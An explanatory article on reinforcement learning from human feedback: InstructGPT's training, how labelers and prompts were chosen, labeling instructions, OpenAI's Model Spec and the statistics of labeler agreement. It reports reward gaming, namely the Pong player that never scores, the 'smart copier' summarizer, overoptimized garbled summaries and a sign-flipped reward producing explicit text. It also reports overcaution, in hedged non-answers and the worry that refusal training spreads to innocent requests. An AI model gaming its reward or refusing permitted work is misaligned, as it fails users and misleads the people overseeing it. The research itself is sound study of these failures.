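# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: how labelers' preferences define the target, where models depart from intent, and how success is judged

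## What the method is for and where it came from

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. It suits tasks where most people can tell a good attempt from a bad one but nobody can write a formula for success. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed in 2017 that it could train AI systems to control simulated robots and play video games. OpenAI then applied it to language models, which assign probabilities to the possible next words in a text. The method became widely known through InstructGPT, a version of the GPT-3 language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions and described in 2022.

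### Why a text predictor does not do what users ask

GPT-3's training rewarded only predicting the next word in a very large body of internet text. But its users wanted it to do the task they described in a prompt, the text a language model responds to.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced InstructGPT, gives an example of a model failing to follow an instruction. The prompt defined the word "serendipity" and ended with the request "Use the word in a sentence." A person working on the project answered with a sentence about running into Margaret and meeting Tom. The largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), did not answer the request. It wrote three new definitions, including "Serendipity means to be happy with what you have", and repeated the request after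 each one.

GPT-3's continuation is quite a good guess about internet text, since a page with one vocabulary exercise probably has several. Nothing in GPT-3's training favoured doing the exercise over adding to the list. Given the same prompt, InstructGPT restated the definition and then used the word in a sentence about a woman who stumbles on a marketing job. The researchers chose this prompt and four others from a set of fifteen to show a range of tasks, but they did not select among the outputs.

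GPT-3 often did better when a user put a few worked examples before the request, because continuing the pattern then meant doing the task. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced the InstructGPT models, describes the training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users struggled to draw out by careful prompting. On this account, InstructGPT differed from GPT-3 mainly in how it used its knowledge.

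Users also want things they don't state. Someone who asks for a summary, for example, expects it to be true. Ouyang and colleagues counted both stated and unstated wants as the user's intention, and they called next-word prediction "misaligned" because it doesn't train a model to satisfy either.

### The three steps

OpenAI's remedy relied on about 40 contractors, known as labelers, and had three steps. First, labelers wrote demonstrations, the responses they thought the model ought to give to a set of prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 further to imitate them. This stage is called supervised fine-tuning. Next, the model wrote several responses to the same prompt and a labeler ranked them, which showed which response the labeler judged better in each pair. The researchers used these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any response a single score and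 is meant to score responses higher if labelers would prefer them. Finally, the language model wrote responses to new prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring responses more likely. The reward model replaces the labelers in this last step, so no labeler reads the responses used for training. Researchers call the language model in training the policy, their general word for a rule that gives each possible action a probability; here the actions are responses. Developers can repeat the last two steps by collecting new comparisons on the improved policy, although most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from models that had only been trained to imitate demonstrations.

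*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier OpenAI paper, gave several reasons not to stop at imitation. Training on demonstrations does not distinguish an invented fact from a slightly odd synonym, since both are departures from the text a person wrote. It also pushes the model to imitate poor demonstrations along with good ones. A labeler who compares two responses can rank the one with the invented fact lower.

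### Robots, games and summaries

The procedure is older than its use on text. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards the actions that earn more. Someone has to define that reward, and it is unclear how to do so for a task like scrambling an egg. A person could give rewards directly, but the program may need thousands of hours of experience, which is more than people can practically watch.

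Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, got around this by asking people about a small sample of the program's behaviour and fitting a reward function to their answers. A contractor watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one, called them equal or declined to compare them. The researchers preferred comparisons to marks out of ten because people were more consistent when comparing. Others had already learned rewards from human ratings, but on much simpler problems. The advance in 2017 was in scale, with people judging less than 1 percent of the program's interactions with its environment.

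Simulated robots trained with 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. Atari games took 5,500 comparisons and the results were less consistent. In Qbert, the program never learned to beat the first level. The researchers also taught a simulated hopping robot to do backflips, for which they had no reward function, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of their own time. In a few cases, training on human judgements worked better than training on the official reward. Players of the driving game Enduro rarely pass another car by chance, so a beginner can learn little from the game's score, but the contractors who made the comparisons tended to favour any progress towards passing. The human results rest on a single training run for each task, so small differences deserve little weight.

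When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the beginning of training, the method sometimes produced a Pong player that learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the same rally repeated forever. Labeler error cannot be the cause, because the researchers generated these comparisons automatically from the game's real score. The reward model was trained only on early play and captured only part of what the game rewards, and the policy then optimized for that part. The researchers concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the policy changes.

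Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to language models already trained on a large amount of text, starting from a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They added a penalty for departing far from the original model, which kept the writing coherent. After only 5,000 judgements, each a choice of the best of four continuations of a passage, labelers preferred the trained model to the original 88 percent of the time for cheerful writing and 86 percent for vivid description.

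When trained to summarize, however, the model became what the researchers called a "smart copier" after 60,000 human judgements. It skipped greetings and preambles, then copied whole sentences from the source 71 percent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 percent for news articles. Labelers preferred its output to summaries written by people for 96 percent of the posts and 84 percent of the articles. They slightly preferred the first three sentences of the source, copied without any model, to the model's summaries.

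The instructions are part of the explanation. Ziegler and colleagues told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, and copied sentences are usually true. When the researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries from each model, they found 26 of the copying model's accurate, compared with 8 from a model trained on human-written summaries. But this does not explain why labelers would rank copied sentences above a person's summary. The researchers suspected that some labelers were mainly checking for copied text, which is a quick way to get through the work. If so, the training worked, and the problem was what the labelers were judging. The researchers' own preferences matched the labelers' poorly. They agreed with one another on the best option about 60 percent of the time and with a hired labeler less than half the time, where guessing would give 25 percent.

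A programming error in the same project showed how literally a model can learn a labeling instruction. A code change reversed the sign of the reward, so training favored the text that labelers would rate lowest. The change also altered the penalty in a way that kept the text fluent. The instructions told labelers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, so while the researchers slept, the model learned to write nothing else, even when the opening passage was innocent.

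Stiennon and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2019 paper, tried to improve the labeling. They collected judgements in large batches, which left time to check quality, and they trained labelers with detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback. Labelers agreed with researchers on 77 percent of two-way comparisons, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73 percent). The models were also larger. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to human-written ones 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a model ten times its size that had only learned to imitate. Some of the advantage came from the trained models writing longer summaries. After a correction for length, people still preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter version to the human-written ones about 65 percent of the time.

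Even with better labels, the reward model matched labelers' preferences imperfectly. To see how far they could trust it, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against one reward model, some lightly and some very hard, and had labelers judge the results. Light training improved the summaries. With harder training, labelers' approval fell well below what the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with their preferences, a problem called overoptimization. One overtrained model summarized a post by a 28-year-old who wanted to take up gymnastics with the words "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby", and continued in the same style, with question marks and swearing. The summary of a post about a landlord and a broken fridge used much the same phrases.

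### InstructGPT: whose preferences, and at what cost

People broadly agree on what a good summary does. Stiennon and colleagues warned that tasks on which people disagree would need much more care, and that researchers' own labels would probably be the wrong standard for them. Ouyang and colleagues took on such tasks with InstructGPT. They kept the three steps but applied them to almost anything OpenAI's customers typed, from stories and brainstorming to factual questions. Labelers preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

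InstructGPT also went wrong in a way that resembles the smart copier. One prompt asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed. InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome, listed unknowns such as the density of the cannonball, and said only at the end that the pumpkin might be obliterated. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their own instructions had caused this. They had asked labelers to reward humility about what one knows, so labelers may have favoured responses that hedged and passed that preference on to the reward model.

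Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the procedure aligns GPT-3 to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their labelers and themselves, and they explicitly did not claim alignment to "human values". They also thought it impossible to train one system that matches everyone's preferences at once. The researchers influenced the target by writing the instructions and settling the hard cases, and customers influenced it by supplying most of the prompts. A labeler's approval of a response is therefore evidence first about the preferences of the labelers' group, and about the user's intent only as far as the labeler guessed it correctly.

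Fine-tuning GPT-3 with human feedback took far less computing than training it in the first place. Such computing is usually measured in petaflop/s-days, each the work of a machine that performs a thousand trillion operations a second for a whole day. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 of them. For the 175-billion-parameter model, supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 and reinforcement learning took 60, about 1.6 percent of GPT-3's total. The reinforcement learning figure is for PPO-ptx, a version that mixes in some of GPT-3's original training text so that the model does not get worse at other tasks. These figures leave out the labelers' work and the experimental runs, but Ouyang and colleagues said that these, too, cost a fraction of what GPT-3 had. They concluded that more of this training was a better investment than a larger model, at least for their customers' tasks. The low cost depends on GPT-3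 having already been trained, and OpenAI acknowledged that so little extra training has a limited ability to teach the model anything new.

By January 2022 OpenAI had made InstructGPT models the default on its API, the service that lets customers' software use its models. The deployed versions were trained on the same human feedback as the models in the paper, but by a slightly different method. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic later used RLHF in training ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, respectively.

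## Choosing the prompts, the labelers and their instructions

Before training InstructGPT, OpenAI had to decide which prompts the model would practise on, who would judge the responses and what those people should look for. These decisions set the target for training because every later step relied on the data they produced.

### Where the prompts came from

Ouyang and colleagues needed prompts that read like instructions, but GPT-3's users seldom wrote them. Users had learned to give GPT-3 something to continue, such as a list of baby names that breaks off after the second name. The researchers therefore asked labelers to write the first prompts. For some, labelers wrote any task that came to mind, as long as the tasks were varied. For others, they wrote an instruction followed by several worked examples, such as tweets with the sentiment of each. For the rest, they worked from the plans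 people had described when applying to use OpenAI's API. One labeler first rewrote those plans as vague tasks to keep the applicants anonymous.

OpenAI trained an early model to imitate labelers' answers to these prompts and released it in early 2021. Customers could now type instructions and expect a useful answer, and they became the main source of prompts. The researchers took prompts only from the Playground, a web page for trying out the models, not from customers' finished products. Consent was easier to get there because a notice told people who switched to an InstructGPT model that OpenAI might train on what they typed. The researchers removed near-duplicates and training prompts that contained personal information, and took at most 200 prompts from each user. The average customer contributed only about five prompts to the reward model's training data, so the cap mainly affected a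 few heavy users. Test prompts came from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data.

Labelers and customers contributed in very different proportions to the three stages of training:

| Stage | Training prompts written by labelers | Training prompts from customers |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Reward model, trained on rankings | 6,623 | 26,584 |
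| Reinforcement learning, with no human labels | 0 | 31,144 |

Labelers wrote nearly nine-tenths of the prompts for demonstrations. That share is high partly because the researchers could turn one instruction with several worked examples into several prompts by showing different examples each time. The demonstrations for these prompts averaged 38 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 88 for customers' prompts. The model therefore first learned to imitate mostly short answers to tasks that labelers had invented. Customers' requests made up most of the prompts in the later stages.

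Of the customers' prompts for the reward model, 45.6 percent asked for new writing, such as a story or an advertisement. Open questions, which come with no text to consult, made up 12.4 percent, brainstorming 11.2 percent, chat 8.4 percent and rewriting 6.6 percent. Summaries, classification and questions about a supplied text each made up less than 5 percent. More than 96 percent of the data was in English. Much of this material, such as short stories, has no single correct answer, so labelers had to rely on taste to decide which response was better.

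Gaps in the prompts matter too. InstructGPT tended to accept false premises in questions, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was because few training prompts contained them.

### Why public task collections did worse

Using public data would have avoided most of this work, but OpenAI's labelers liked the resulting models less than InstructGPT. Other researchers had trained instruction-following models on FLAN and T0, two collections of standard language-processing datasets reworded as instructions. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 separately on about a million examples from each collection. From each training run they kept the version that scored highest with their own reward model, which should have made the labelers more likely to prefer it. The labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78 percent of the time and to the T0 model 79 percent of the time.

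The researchers gave two explanations. First, public datasets favour tasks that a computer can mark, such as classification and question answering, but these made up only about 18 percent of customers' prompts. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 percent. Second, it is hard to make public datasets as varied as what real users type.

The figures of 78 and 79 percent overstate what the prompts contributed, because InstructGPT had also gone through reinforcement learning and the other two models had not. The supervised fine-tuning model is a fairer comparison, since, like those two, it learned only by imitation. Against it, the FLAN model won 29.8 percent of comparisons and the T0 model 26.8 percent. Training on about 13,000 prompts with answers by labelers thus produced much better results than training on a million public examples.

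Even this comparison does not isolate the choice of prompts, because labelers both wrote the demonstrations and judged the outputs, and the test prompts came from OpenAI's customers. Models trained on the public collections might have done better on a test of reading comprehension. Ouyang and colleagues thought the most broadly capable model would be trained on both kinds of data.

### Guessing what an absent user wanted

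Labelers had only the text of a prompt to work from. The researchers asked them to infer what its author wanted and to skip it if the task was very unclear. The task was sometimes explicit, as in "Write a story about a wise frog", but sometimes a labeler had to work it out from a couple of finished frog stories or the opening line of one. The paper's sample prompts, which the researchers invented to resemble real ones, include the bare phrase "start with where". Labelers marked about 8 percent of the reward model's training prompts as ambiguous.

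Labelers also could not see how a response would be used. At first the researchers asked them whether each response was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because labelers had to speculate too much about how customers would use the text. Abusive text is harmful if it comes from a chatbot, for example, but it may be useful to someone building an abuse filter. Labelers instead answered narrower questions, such as whether a response contained violent content or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant.

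Sometimes the person who wrote the prompt was not the person who would read the answer. A business might want a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible, which those people may not want. A labeler who saw only the prompt could not notice the conflict.

Someone's intention might be the wrong thing to train on, even if it is guessed perfectly. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguished six things an AI system might follow. A system that follows instructions does what someone literally asks, as when King Midas got his wish that everything he touched would turn to gold. A system that follows expressed intentions does what the person meant. This takes a good grasp of language and custom, and the system would still serve people who are misinformed or mean harm. A system could instead follow revealed preferences, the wants that people's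 behaviour suggests. Gabriel saw little reason to give these much authority, because many different goals can explain the same behaviour, addicts choose things that harm them, and people who have had few opportunities may have learned to want little.

The remaining aims are further from anything a developer can observe. Informed preferences are what a person would want if they were rational and knew the facts. Using them corrects for mistakes, but a well-informed person can still want to hurt someone. Interests are what is objectively good for a person, such as health, security and education. But stealing might be in someone's interest, so Gabriel turned to values, meaning what the system morally ought to do according to an individual or a society. A system built on values can combine the other aims, for instance by letting people direct it as they wish unless this would harm somebody else.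 Someone must then choose the values, and Gabriel argued that, since people reasonably disagree about morality, the task is to find fair principles they could all endorse rather than the true moral theory.

A label in InstructGPT's data comes closest to an expressed intention, but it reflects a labeler's guess at what the user intended. Ouyang and colleagues discussed Gabriel's distinctions and wrote that they had aligned their model to inferred user intention "for simplicity". The labels record choices made by paid labelers under written rules, so they do not show users' revealed preferences. Labelers also had to consider truth and harmlessness under those rules, which brought in the interests of the user and of other people. A ranking records only the order of the responses, so nobody can later separate the labeler's guess about intent from the standards that OpenAI added.

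Using labelers has one advantage over learning from users' behaviour. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), which returns to Gabriel's list, warns that developers rely heavily on what people's clicks suggest they want, although a person may click on a link without benefiting from it. A labeler judges an answer meant for someone else, and so has less reason to favour something tempting but unhelpful. However, the labeler knows almost nothing about the user's circumstances.

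### Who the labelers were

OpenAI found its labelers through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labeling company Scale AI. Candidates first took a screening test. They flagged text that could arouse strong negative feelings because it was toxic, sexual, violent or political, and they ranked several responses to the same prompt. The researchers measured how closely the flags and rankings matched their own. Candidates also wrote demonstrations for sensitive prompts that called for a nuanced answer, and the researchers scored these from 1 to 7. Finally, the researchers asked candidates for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

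The researchers looked for 75 percent agreement on the flags and the rankings, and an average mark of 6 out of 7 for the demonstrations. For comparison, the labelers they hired agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. The researchers did not apply the cutoffs strictly, and the final choice was subjective because the last question had no score. That question was meant to help them assemble a team that could recognize offence to many groups, since OpenAI could not legally hire people for their demographic characteristics.

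Ouyang and colleagues asked the labelers about their backgrounds in a voluntary, anonymous survey, which only 19 of them answered. One person therefore shifts a result by about 5 percentage points, and the half of the team that did not reply may have been different. About three-quarters of the respondents were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. Just over half described themselves as Southeast Asian and just under a third as white. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22 percent each, followed by American at 17 percent.

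The customers whose prompts shaped the model did not represent the public either. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted API users from a waiting list that had started with its own employees, so the list favored people in their networks. People who might be affected by a language model without using one had no part in the process. In its announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that InstructGPT was biased towards the cultural values of English-speaking people because it had been trained to follow instructions in English.

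Ouyang and colleagues kept the team small so that they could talk to the labelers often. To save money, they had only one labeler judge most comparisons, which they recognized hid disagreement. They suggested that when a text particularly affects a minority group, the judgements of labelers from that group should perhaps count for more. Their data did not allow such weighting, since most comparisons had a single judge and the survey of labelers' backgrounds was anonymous. A second group of labelers, who had not taken the screening test, also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, but these labelers came from the same two suppliers as the first group.

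### What the instructions asked for

The labeling instructions changed as the researchers worked out what they wanted to measure. The version in the paper comes from the final evaluations, and it asks labelers to check that responses are helpful, truthful and harmless.

A helpful response does the task the user intended, even if they worded the request badly, and does not ramble. It does not assume "football" means American football. If the prompt is too confusing, it asks for clarification. A truthful response is accurate and does not mislead. For example, a summary should not contain details that are missing from the original. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the response should reject the premise, and the instructions specifically rule out the reply "It's not totally clear". A harmless response does not harm people physically, psychologically or socially, or damage property,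 the environment or institutions that people's wellbeing depends on. It gives no bad real-world advice and contains sexual or violent material only if the user asked for it.

These aims can conflict, and the instructions include a rule for trading them off. For most tasks, labelers should rate a more truthful and harmless response above a more helpful one. The more helpful response should rank higher only if it is much more helpful, it is only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task is not in a high-stakes area such as therapy, loan applications, or medical or legal advice. If two responses are about equally helpful but are untruthful or harmful in different ways, labelers should give the lower rank to the one more likely to harm the end user. If the task does not make clear which one that is, they should mark a tie.

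For borderline cases, the instructions suggest that labelers ask which response they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them with the task. This invites labelers to consult their own preferences instead of asking what the absent user wanted. It also makes a social role the standard. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* later argued that AI systems should answer to standards suited to their social roles, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and not to anyone's preferences. Under that proposal, however, everyone with a stake would negotiate the standards, whereas OpenAI chose the customer assistant role on its own.

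When labelers produced the training data, they put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. In the final evaluations, they put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that this second order reflected "what we really care about". They did not train for it because putting harmlessness first would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests, and they had not worked out how. The right refusals depend on the application, so they thought customers would probably need to be able to adjust them. They also worried that a model trained to refuse would start turning down innocent requests.

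As a result, InstructGPT usually followed instructions even when this could lead to harm, which the researchers called perhaps its greatest limitation. The change of priorities also meant that labelers judged the model by a different standard in the final evaluations than in training. The change probably altered few verdicts through harmlessness, because labelers marked only about 7 percent of the reward model's training prompts as sensitive, and most kinds of harmful content were too rare in responses to customers' prompts for the models to differ significantly. Truthfulness could have affected more verdicts, because a model can invent a detail in response to almost any factual prompt. An answer that looked useful but contained one false claim could win a comparison in training and lose the same comparison in the evaluation.

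### What labelers are for

It is not obvious why a developer should change a model because a labeler prefers one response to another. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) gives three possible reasons, which have different consequences for hiring labelers.

Labelers may only be applying the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. Designers can then freely overrule any label they disagree with. They should hire people who judge as they would, test them against answers the designers have written, and remove those whose answers differ too much.

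On the second account, labels are evidence of something the designers don't already know, and it would be irrational to ignore them. Whom to hire depends on what the evidence is about. Labelers who check medical claims need relevant knowledge. If the designers want to know what a community finds offensive, they need a representative sample of that community, or people who are unusually good at predicting its reactions. They should not expect a representative sample to agree, since the spread of opinion is part of what they want to learn.

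The third possibility is that labelers have authority, meaning the right to settle the matter even if they are wrong. Coyne compares a group with this authority to a small legislature. A lone contractor does not have this right, but a group might acquire it if it is a random or representative sample of the population and the developer agrees to be bound by its decisions. Screening out people who disagree with the developer would then remove the independence that gives the group its authority.

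The wording of a labeling question can favour one account of the labelers' role over another. When labelers are asked which response best fits company policy, they stand in for the designers. When they are asked whether most people would find a response offensive, they provide evidence of what people think. When they are asked whether the system should be able to produce it, they are given part of the decision.

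Coyne classes InstructGPT as a case of extension. The screening test supports this, since most of it compared candidates with the researchers or relied on the researchers' marks. Coyne also quotes Ouyang and colleagues as saying that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers. But they also named labelers and customers as influences, so the quotation is weaker support than it appears.

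Coyne allows for a case that fits InstructGPT better, in which designers want labelers to track something other than the designers' own opinions. Designers should then hire people who are good at tracking it. Ouyang and colleagues wanted labelers to work out what users meant. The screening test did not measure this directly, because it compared candidates' rankings with those of researchers, who had not written the prompts and were guessing too. A direct test would have compared candidates' choices with the users' own.

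Coyne also criticizes the instruction to check that responses are helpful, truthful and harmless. Labelers could take it as a request to apply company policy, their own standards or the community's, and the data would mix all three. In the researchers' survey, all 19 respondents agreed that the instructions made their task clear. That is only weak evidence against Coyne, because labelers who each interpreted the instructions differently would also have found them clear.

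As Coyne describes it, Anthropic's early RLHF work instead let workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. The company chose workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and did not filter them by agreement. Coyne reads this as treating labels as evidence. However, Anthropic also discussed hard cases with workers in a chat channel, which would have mixed its own judgement with theirs.

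Coyne advises developers to collect different kinds of judgement separately instead of looking for one answer. A company may decide for itself whether its model sounds excited or neutral. It should seek evidence about the facts to judge whether a drug dose is accurate, and evidence about community standards to judge whether something is offensive. Coyne favours giving a representative group authority over political controversies, such as whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. Coyne concedes that separate collections would cost more and that a developer would still have to decide how much each should count when they conflict, and adds that the same three options arise again for that decision.

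### Written specifications of behaviour

OpenAI now sets out the behaviour it wants in a long public document, the Model Spec, first released in 2024. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that a short goal such as "be helpful and safe" would not be enough, even for a very intelligent model, because what counts as helpful and safe depends on context and value judgements, which intelligence alone does not settle. A short goal would also give people no specific rules to debate and would leave the decisions to the model.

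The Model Spec handles conflicts through what OpenAI calls the chain of command, which gives each rule and instruction a level of authority. Neither users nor the businesses that build on the model can override the hard rules, so the model should refuse to help someone make a bomb. Most other rules are defaults. For example, a user who asks the model to make fun of them can set aside the default against abuse. Only an explicit instruction can change the default of truthfulness, whereas the model may adjust its tone to suit the context. The chain of command is an answer to a problem that Ouyang and colleagues had put off, which was how to make a model refuse some requests while leaving customers in control of the rest. The Model Spec also commits OpenAI to optimizing responses for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on its site that does users no good.

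OpenAI has revised the document twice in recent months. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the August 2026 version clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, one of InstructGPT's weaknesses. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects the company's announcements, records a larger revision on October 29. That revision reorganized the guidance around five values, so faithfulness to human intent is now, in Gabriel's terms, one principle among several. The other four are harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

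Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, dozens of employees have written parts of it, and representatives of several departments approve the final text. The company also collects outside opinions through feedback forms, published criticism and a public input programme called collective alignment, and it reports that many changes have come from public feedback. On Coyne's account, this treats the public as a source of evidence. The public has no authority over the text, because OpenAI still decides which suggestions to adopt.

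OpenAI describes the Model Spec as a target and acknowledges that its models do not yet fully meet it, partly because no training can cover every situation and models can learn the right answers for unintended reasons. To measure compliance, OpenAI gives a separate model, GPT-5 Thinking, the Model Spec, a conversation and a rubric, and has it score the response from 1 to 7. It takes the median of five scores. When the automated grader and a human label disagree, OpenAI reviews the case by hand and considers whether the rubric, the grader or the human was wrong. OpenAI now uses the Model Spec to judge human labels, whereas most of the labels used to train InstructGPT's reward model were taken as given.

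Anthropic uses its written principles, which it calls a constitution, more directly in training. In its Constitutional AI method, people choose the principles, and a language model replaces human labelers in applying them to rank responses. Coyne observes that the choice of principles is an extension of the designers' judgement. How the model interprets them depends on what it learned from its original training text, which may reflect community standards, moral reasoning or both. In a variant called Collective Constitutional AI, an outside group selected to be representative chooses the principles, so the question of representation concerns that group instead of the labelers.

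### Wider samples

Other researchers have kept human judges but sought a broader range of them. The PRISM project collected preferences from 1,500 people in 75 countries, compared with about 40 labelers for InstructGPT. It found that what people want from a model is subjective and depends on context, according to the summary in *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026).

Even a representative sample may not yield a single answer to train on. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians in which 49 percent supported privileges for the Bumiputera (Malays and indigenous groups) and 48 percent preferred equal treatment regardless of race and religion. A model trained to satisfy the national majority would be following a one-point margin. The national figures also hid large differences between groups, with 73 percent of Malay respondents supporting the privileges and 65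 percent of respondents in East Malaysia supporting equal treatment.

Chua and colleagues recruited 20 Malaysians from several ethnic groups and age bands to test whether people in such a society accept more than one answer. The researchers based 107 prompts on topics from Malaysian online discussions. Three participants judged three responses to each prompt and could accept as many as they liked. For 79 percent of the prompts, at least two responses were each accepted by two or more participants. A method that keeps only the most popular response would discard the other accepted ones.

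Chua and colleagues take this as a sign that different responses are valid from different cultural or historical points of view. Their example is Malaysia's independence, which one person might date to 1957, when Malaya became independent, and another to 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. But the 79 percent figure is poor evidence for that interpretation. Participants accepted 65 percent of the responses they saw. If each judgement had been random and independent, with a 65 percent chance of acceptance, about 80 percent of the prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. The result shows that participants often accepted several answers, but not whether their reasons were cultural. Their written justifications are more relevant to that question, and Chua and colleagues use them to argue that some of the discarded responses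 reflected coherent local views.

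## Collecting judgements and finding out what they reward

### Rating, then ranking

Labelers judged InstructGPT's responses on a web page that showed the prompt beside one response at a time. They first rated its overall quality from 1 (worst) to 7 (best), then answered yes/no questions about it. Ouyang and colleagues list eleven such questions. Some concerned how well the response did the task, such as whether it followed the instruction, kept to any limit the user had set or made up facts. Others covered whether it gave harmful advice, denigrated a protected group or expressed an opinion.

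Labelers then saw all the responses to the prompt together and ranked them from best to worst. The researchers encouraged them to give responses of similar quality the same rank. The researchers trained the reward model only on the rankings, and used the ratings and yes/no answers to compare finished models.

Each labeler ranked four to nine responses at once, which produced comparisons quickly. A list of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. A labeler who ranks nine responses instead of four reads a little over twice as much text but supplies six times as many comparisons.

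Those 36 comparisons carry less information than 36 separate judgements would, because they all come from one person in one sitting and many follow from the others. A labeler who ranks A above B and B above C has also ranked A above C, even if they never compared A and C directly. The researchers also dropped ties before training, so the reward model wasn't trained on cases in which a labeler found two responses equally good.

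*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that people express significantly different preferences when they rate responses than when they rank them. The finding comes from *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), which repeated the analysis with four different random sets of three annotators. The amount of inconsistency varied little between sets (a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points), so a few careless annotators cannot explain it.

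### One labeler per comparison

OpenAI paid for only one judgement of most comparisons. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a nine-month effort to collect preference data, in which each pair took an annotator between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and cost between $0.10 and $0.70. Collecting three judgements per pair would triple the bill or, on the same budget, cut the number of pairs to a third.

In the earlier summarization project, Stiennon and colleagues found that extra judgements raised agreement with a researcher's choice from 72 percent for a single labeler to 77 percent for the majority choice of three labelers.

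With a fixed budget, however, it may be better to label more items than to collect more labels for each one. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) simulated this choice on three collections of emotion labels. At all 15 budget levels, spreading the labels over more items did better than concentrating them on fewer, and at 14 it did significantly better. Extra labels on the same item did help, but the second extra label added only about a third as much information as the first. Preferences may behave differently from emotion labels. More data also doesn't always help. In the Skywork project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the training data produced almost no improvement.

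When each comparison gets only one label, the data does not show whether labelers would all agree or split evenly.

### What agreement says about the limits of prediction

Ouyang and colleagues found that training labelers agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5 percent of the time, about as often as the researchers in the summarization project did (73 ± 4 percent). Labelers who had not taken the screening test agreed more often, 77.3 ± 1.3 percent of the time. They judged only responses used for evaluation, not training, so their pairs may have been easier.

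Agreement limits how well any model can predict a labeler's choice. Suppose that a share q of labelers would pick the more popular response in a pair, so that q lies between ½ and 1. Two labelers who choose independently agree if both pick the popular response or both pick the other one:

chance of agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

A predictor that does not know which labeler will judge the pair can do no better than name the popular response, and it is right with probability q. Now let d = 2q − 1, the margin by which the popular response wins. This is 0 for a coin flip and 1 for a unanimous choice. Averaging over all pairs and ignoring ties gives:

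agreement = (1 + average of d²) / 2

best possible accuracy = (1 + average of d) / 2

Agreement of 0.726 means that the average of d² is 2 × 0.726 − 1 = 0.452. The average of d could still take a range of values:

- Since d is never more than 1, d² is never more than d, so the average of d is at least 0.452. The best possible accuracy is then 72.6 percent. This happens if 45.2 percent of pairs are completely clear and the rest are coin flips.
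- The average of d cannot exceed the square root of the average of d², which is √0.452 = 0.672. The best possible accuracy is then 83.6 percent. This happens if every pair is equally uncertain, with about 84 percent of labelers on one side.

InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of labelers whose data they had trained on with 72.4 percent accuracy, and those of other labelers with 69.6 percent. How close this is to the best possible accuracy depends on how uncertainty was spread across the pairs, which can't be determined from the rate of agreement between labelers alone. If most pairs were either clear or evenly split, the reward models had learned nearly everything they could. If all pairs were equally uncertain, the models fell 11 to 14 points short of the best possible accuracy.

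In the summarization data, using the majority vote of three labelers instead of one labeler's choice raised agreement with researchers from 72 to 77 percent. If every pair had been either clear or a coin flip, the vote would not have raised agreement at all, because the majority choice on a coin-flip pair is still random. If every pair had been equally uncertain, agreement should have risen to about 78 percent. The result suggests that most summary comparisons were moderately uncertain and that the limit was near the top of the range, assuming that researchers and labelers made their choices in the same way. InstructGPT's tasks were more varied, so this may not apply to them.

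Researchers often treat the agreement rate itself as the limit. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) calls 71.4 percent agreement among its experts a "practical upper bound" and concludes that its model, which was 65.7 percent accurate, errs mostly on ambiguous cases. By the algebra above, the true limit could be as high as 82.7 percent. *TripScore* (2025), a paper on travel planning, assumes instead that all cases are equally uncertain, and calculates a limit of 83.9 percent from 71.7 percent agreement.

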